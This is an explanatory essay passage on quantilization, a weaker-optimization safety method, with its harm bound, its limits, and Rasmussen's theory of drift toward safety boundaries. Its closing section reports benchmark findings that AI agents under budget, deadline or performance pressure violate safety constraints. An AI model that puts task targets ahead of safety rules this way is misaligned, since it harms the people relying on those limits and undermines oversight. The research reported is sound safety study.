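Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a form of weaker search with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans people ordinarily choose. It ranks them by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

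*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick will almost certainly be fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution. The kept plans have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer picks each of them with probability D(a)/q and never picks the others. (If a plan straddles the cut-off, its probability is lower than D(a)/q.) Let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can't be negative. Then:

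expected harm ≤ Σ h(a)D(a)/q over the kept plans ≤ (1/q) × Σ h(a)D(a) over all plans

The second step adds the harm of the rejected plans, which can only increase the sum. The last sum is the expected harm of drawing from the trusted distribution, so drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times that expected harm, and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times. The proof does not require anyone to know which plans are harmful.

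The proxy with rare errors shows how the choice of q works out:

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of choices with an error | Average target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Errors make up 0.1% of the trusted distribution. In every row, their share of the quantilizer's choices reaches its maximum, 1/q times 0.1%, because errors raise the proxy and so all fall in the top fraction. The share of violations can also reach this maximum at a binding constraint. If the plant ran above the true limit in one of every 1,000 recorded hours, those hours were also the most profitable, so a quantilizer with q at 10% would break the limit in 1% of its choices.

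Taylor also proved that no other method can get a higher estimated value under the same cap on harm. Any method that makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as before would exceed that cap if all the harm came from that plan. This includes methods that maximize a weighted sum of estimated value and resemblance to past behaviour, because they tend to settle on a single plan.

### What the guarantee leaves out

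The cap is a multiple of the trusted distribution's harm, so calculating it requires knowing how large that harm is. The plant's 1,000 safe hours at 80 tonnes showed only that the failure rate was probably under 0.3% an hour. If those hours are the trusted distribution and q is 1%, the cap on the failure rate is 30% an hour, which is too high to be reassuring.

The cap's usefulness also depends on how harm is measured. Suppose a log records every overpressure as one incident, whether it barely moves a gauge or bursts the vessel. A quantilizer with q at 10% causes at most 10 times the ordinary number of incidents, but this cap doesn't limit how severe they are. The proof does apply separately to burst vessels, and even to kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, but nobody can calculate the cap for a harm whose ordinary rate is unknown.

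In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey examined what happens if plans can also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the trusted plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. If the harmful half has the higher estimates, a quantilizer that keeps the top half loses 1,000 every time, while someone who copies the trusted distribution loses nothing on average. Carey proved that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying has any guarantee. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited and hidden harms are not.

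The blog post *when to use quantilization* defends the reliance on human behaviour by arguing that people who write an objective may leave out some possible failures, but should seldom leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is reasonable for a single decision but weaker for a long series, where ordinary quantilizers do badly, according to MIRI. If a quantilizer with q at 10% makes ten separate choices, it can make a particular sequence of plans 10 billion times as likely as it would be under human behaviour, so it may give almost no protection against a harm that takes ten steps to bring about.

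Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to travel far without falling, but it was scored on its average forward lean. A program that maximized the score made the robot lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers achieved the intended goals better than the maximizers did in all three tasks.

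The quantilizer that kept the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation on the one-legged robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey had 380 demonstrations of pinball, so the top 1% gave the quantilizer only about four games to learn from. A commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls training quantilizers an open problem.

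*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this family of methods because optimizing less strongly restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the objective is sound. This is a strong objection when the objective is mostly right, but it doesn't apply to a margin on one doubtful constraint, which leaves planning in the rest of the problem unrestricted.

### Drift toward the boundary

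Ordinary human behaviour is the natural choice for a trusted distribution, but it may already be close to a safety limit. Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of industrial safety research to argue that work tends to move toward such limits.

Rasmussen pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from the first boundary. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures push the work toward the third. Day-to-day changes in conditions also make people vary how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. Through these variations, people find ways to save money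 or effort.

In Rasmussen's account, an organization can drift toward an accident without anyone deciding to take a risk. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, people in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, schedules, crew working patterns and docking. Each was trying to cut costs, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen finds a similar drift in court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These cases make the mechanism credible, but they are all accidents, so they can't show how often companies under the same pressure stay safe.

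Backup protections can hide the drift. If a plant has both an alarm and a relief valve, switching off the alarm has no visible effect while the valve works. The crew that maintains the valve may also be relying on the alarm. Rasmussen therefore expects such defences to decay wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates.

### People and optimizers at the same limit

Rasmussen's workers and the plant's optimizer both end up near a limit. The optimizer calculates the limit from a model and can move to it in one step, while workers usually approach it gradually in the real plant and may notice signs of trouble on the way.

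Suppose a valve rattles in half of the hours that the plant runs between 97 and 100 tonnes, and the crew backs off as soon as it hears the rattle. Starting from 80, the crew raises throughput by the same amount every hour:

| Increase each hour | Hours between 97 and 100 tonnes | Chance of passing 100 with no warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 tonne | 4 | 6% |
| 2 tonnes | 2 | 25% |
| 4 tonnes | 1 | 50% |
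| Straight to an estimate of 103 | 0 | 100% |

The crew doesn't need to model the pressure or estimate the limit, because the valve responds to the true pressure. Small steps matter as much as the warning, since they give the valve more chances to rattle. If it rattled only 5% of the time, even a crew taking 1-tonne steps would get no warning 81% of the time, and might take each hour without a rattle as evidence that the next step was safe.

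The crew also has to be able to survive the warning. If the first sign of trouble is a burst vessel, the crew learns of the danger too late, even if it takes small steps. A crew that heeds the rattle and settles at 96 tonnes still faces some risk. If throughput varies around 96 with a standard deviation of 2, it exceeds 100 for nearly four hours a week.

Workers often know things that the model leaves out, such as a gauge that sticks in cold weather. But each may know only their own part of the operation, as at Zeebrugge. Suppose a ship can lose 10 units of stability before it is in danger, and four departments each believe that using up 3 is harmless. If each uses 3, the ship loses 12, even though every department stayed within its own limit. An optimizer with one constraint on the total would rule this out, but only if someone had included all four effects in the model.

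People also tend to use up safety margins. Rasmussen warns that if a redesign increases the distance between normal operation and loss of control, people will very likely adapt by moving closer to the limit again. His examples are radar and anti-lock brakes. The redesign can even reduce safety if it makes the loss of control more abrupt. Safety campaigns push people back from the limit, but only while they last.

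If an engineer requires an optimizer to stay 6.6 tonnes an hour below the estimated limit, it will do so on its thousandth run exactly as on its first. I think this is the best argument for trusting an optimizer over a crew, but people still set the margin. The engineer's managers face the pressures that Rasmussen describes, and after a quiet year 6.6 tonnes an hour will look like a lot of lost profit. The drift toward the limit can then continue as they reduce the margin.

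Better information also helps a crew and an optimizer in different ways. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and give people practice at handling it, since working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a large margin that wears away. A crew with an accurate pressure gauge can stop at 98. If an optimizer has no margin, a more accurate model makes its overshoots smaller but no less frequent. Engineers can give an optimizer some of the crew's advantages by limiting its step size and measuring the real pressure after each step.

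### How close AI agents work to their limits

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now face similar pressures. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) considers agents with too little budget, a close deadline or unreliable tools, and hypothesizes that even well-behaved agents will then put the task ahead of safety rules. The effect would resemble that of Rasmussen's cost pressure, but it wouldn't take years of drift to appear.

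*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 leading models in 40 scenarios that pressured them to meet performance targets. The models varied widely in safety, and newer generations were not consistently safer. Agents could often recognize afterwards that their conduct had been wrong, but this ability did not reliably prevent the misconduct. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures rule violations by agents working for long periods in realistic workplaces.

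There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how much slack such agents leave when they obey the rules. Violation counts don't measure this slack. An agent that spends $999 of a $1,000 budget and one that spends $600 both stay within the limit, but if prices were 1% higher than expected, only the first would go over budget.

The evidence on other automated planners is better but mixed. Thind and colleagues' solver mostly stopped right at the learned limit on the reactor and the chemical plant, while Tangri and Calliess's running robot stayed far below its energy budget.
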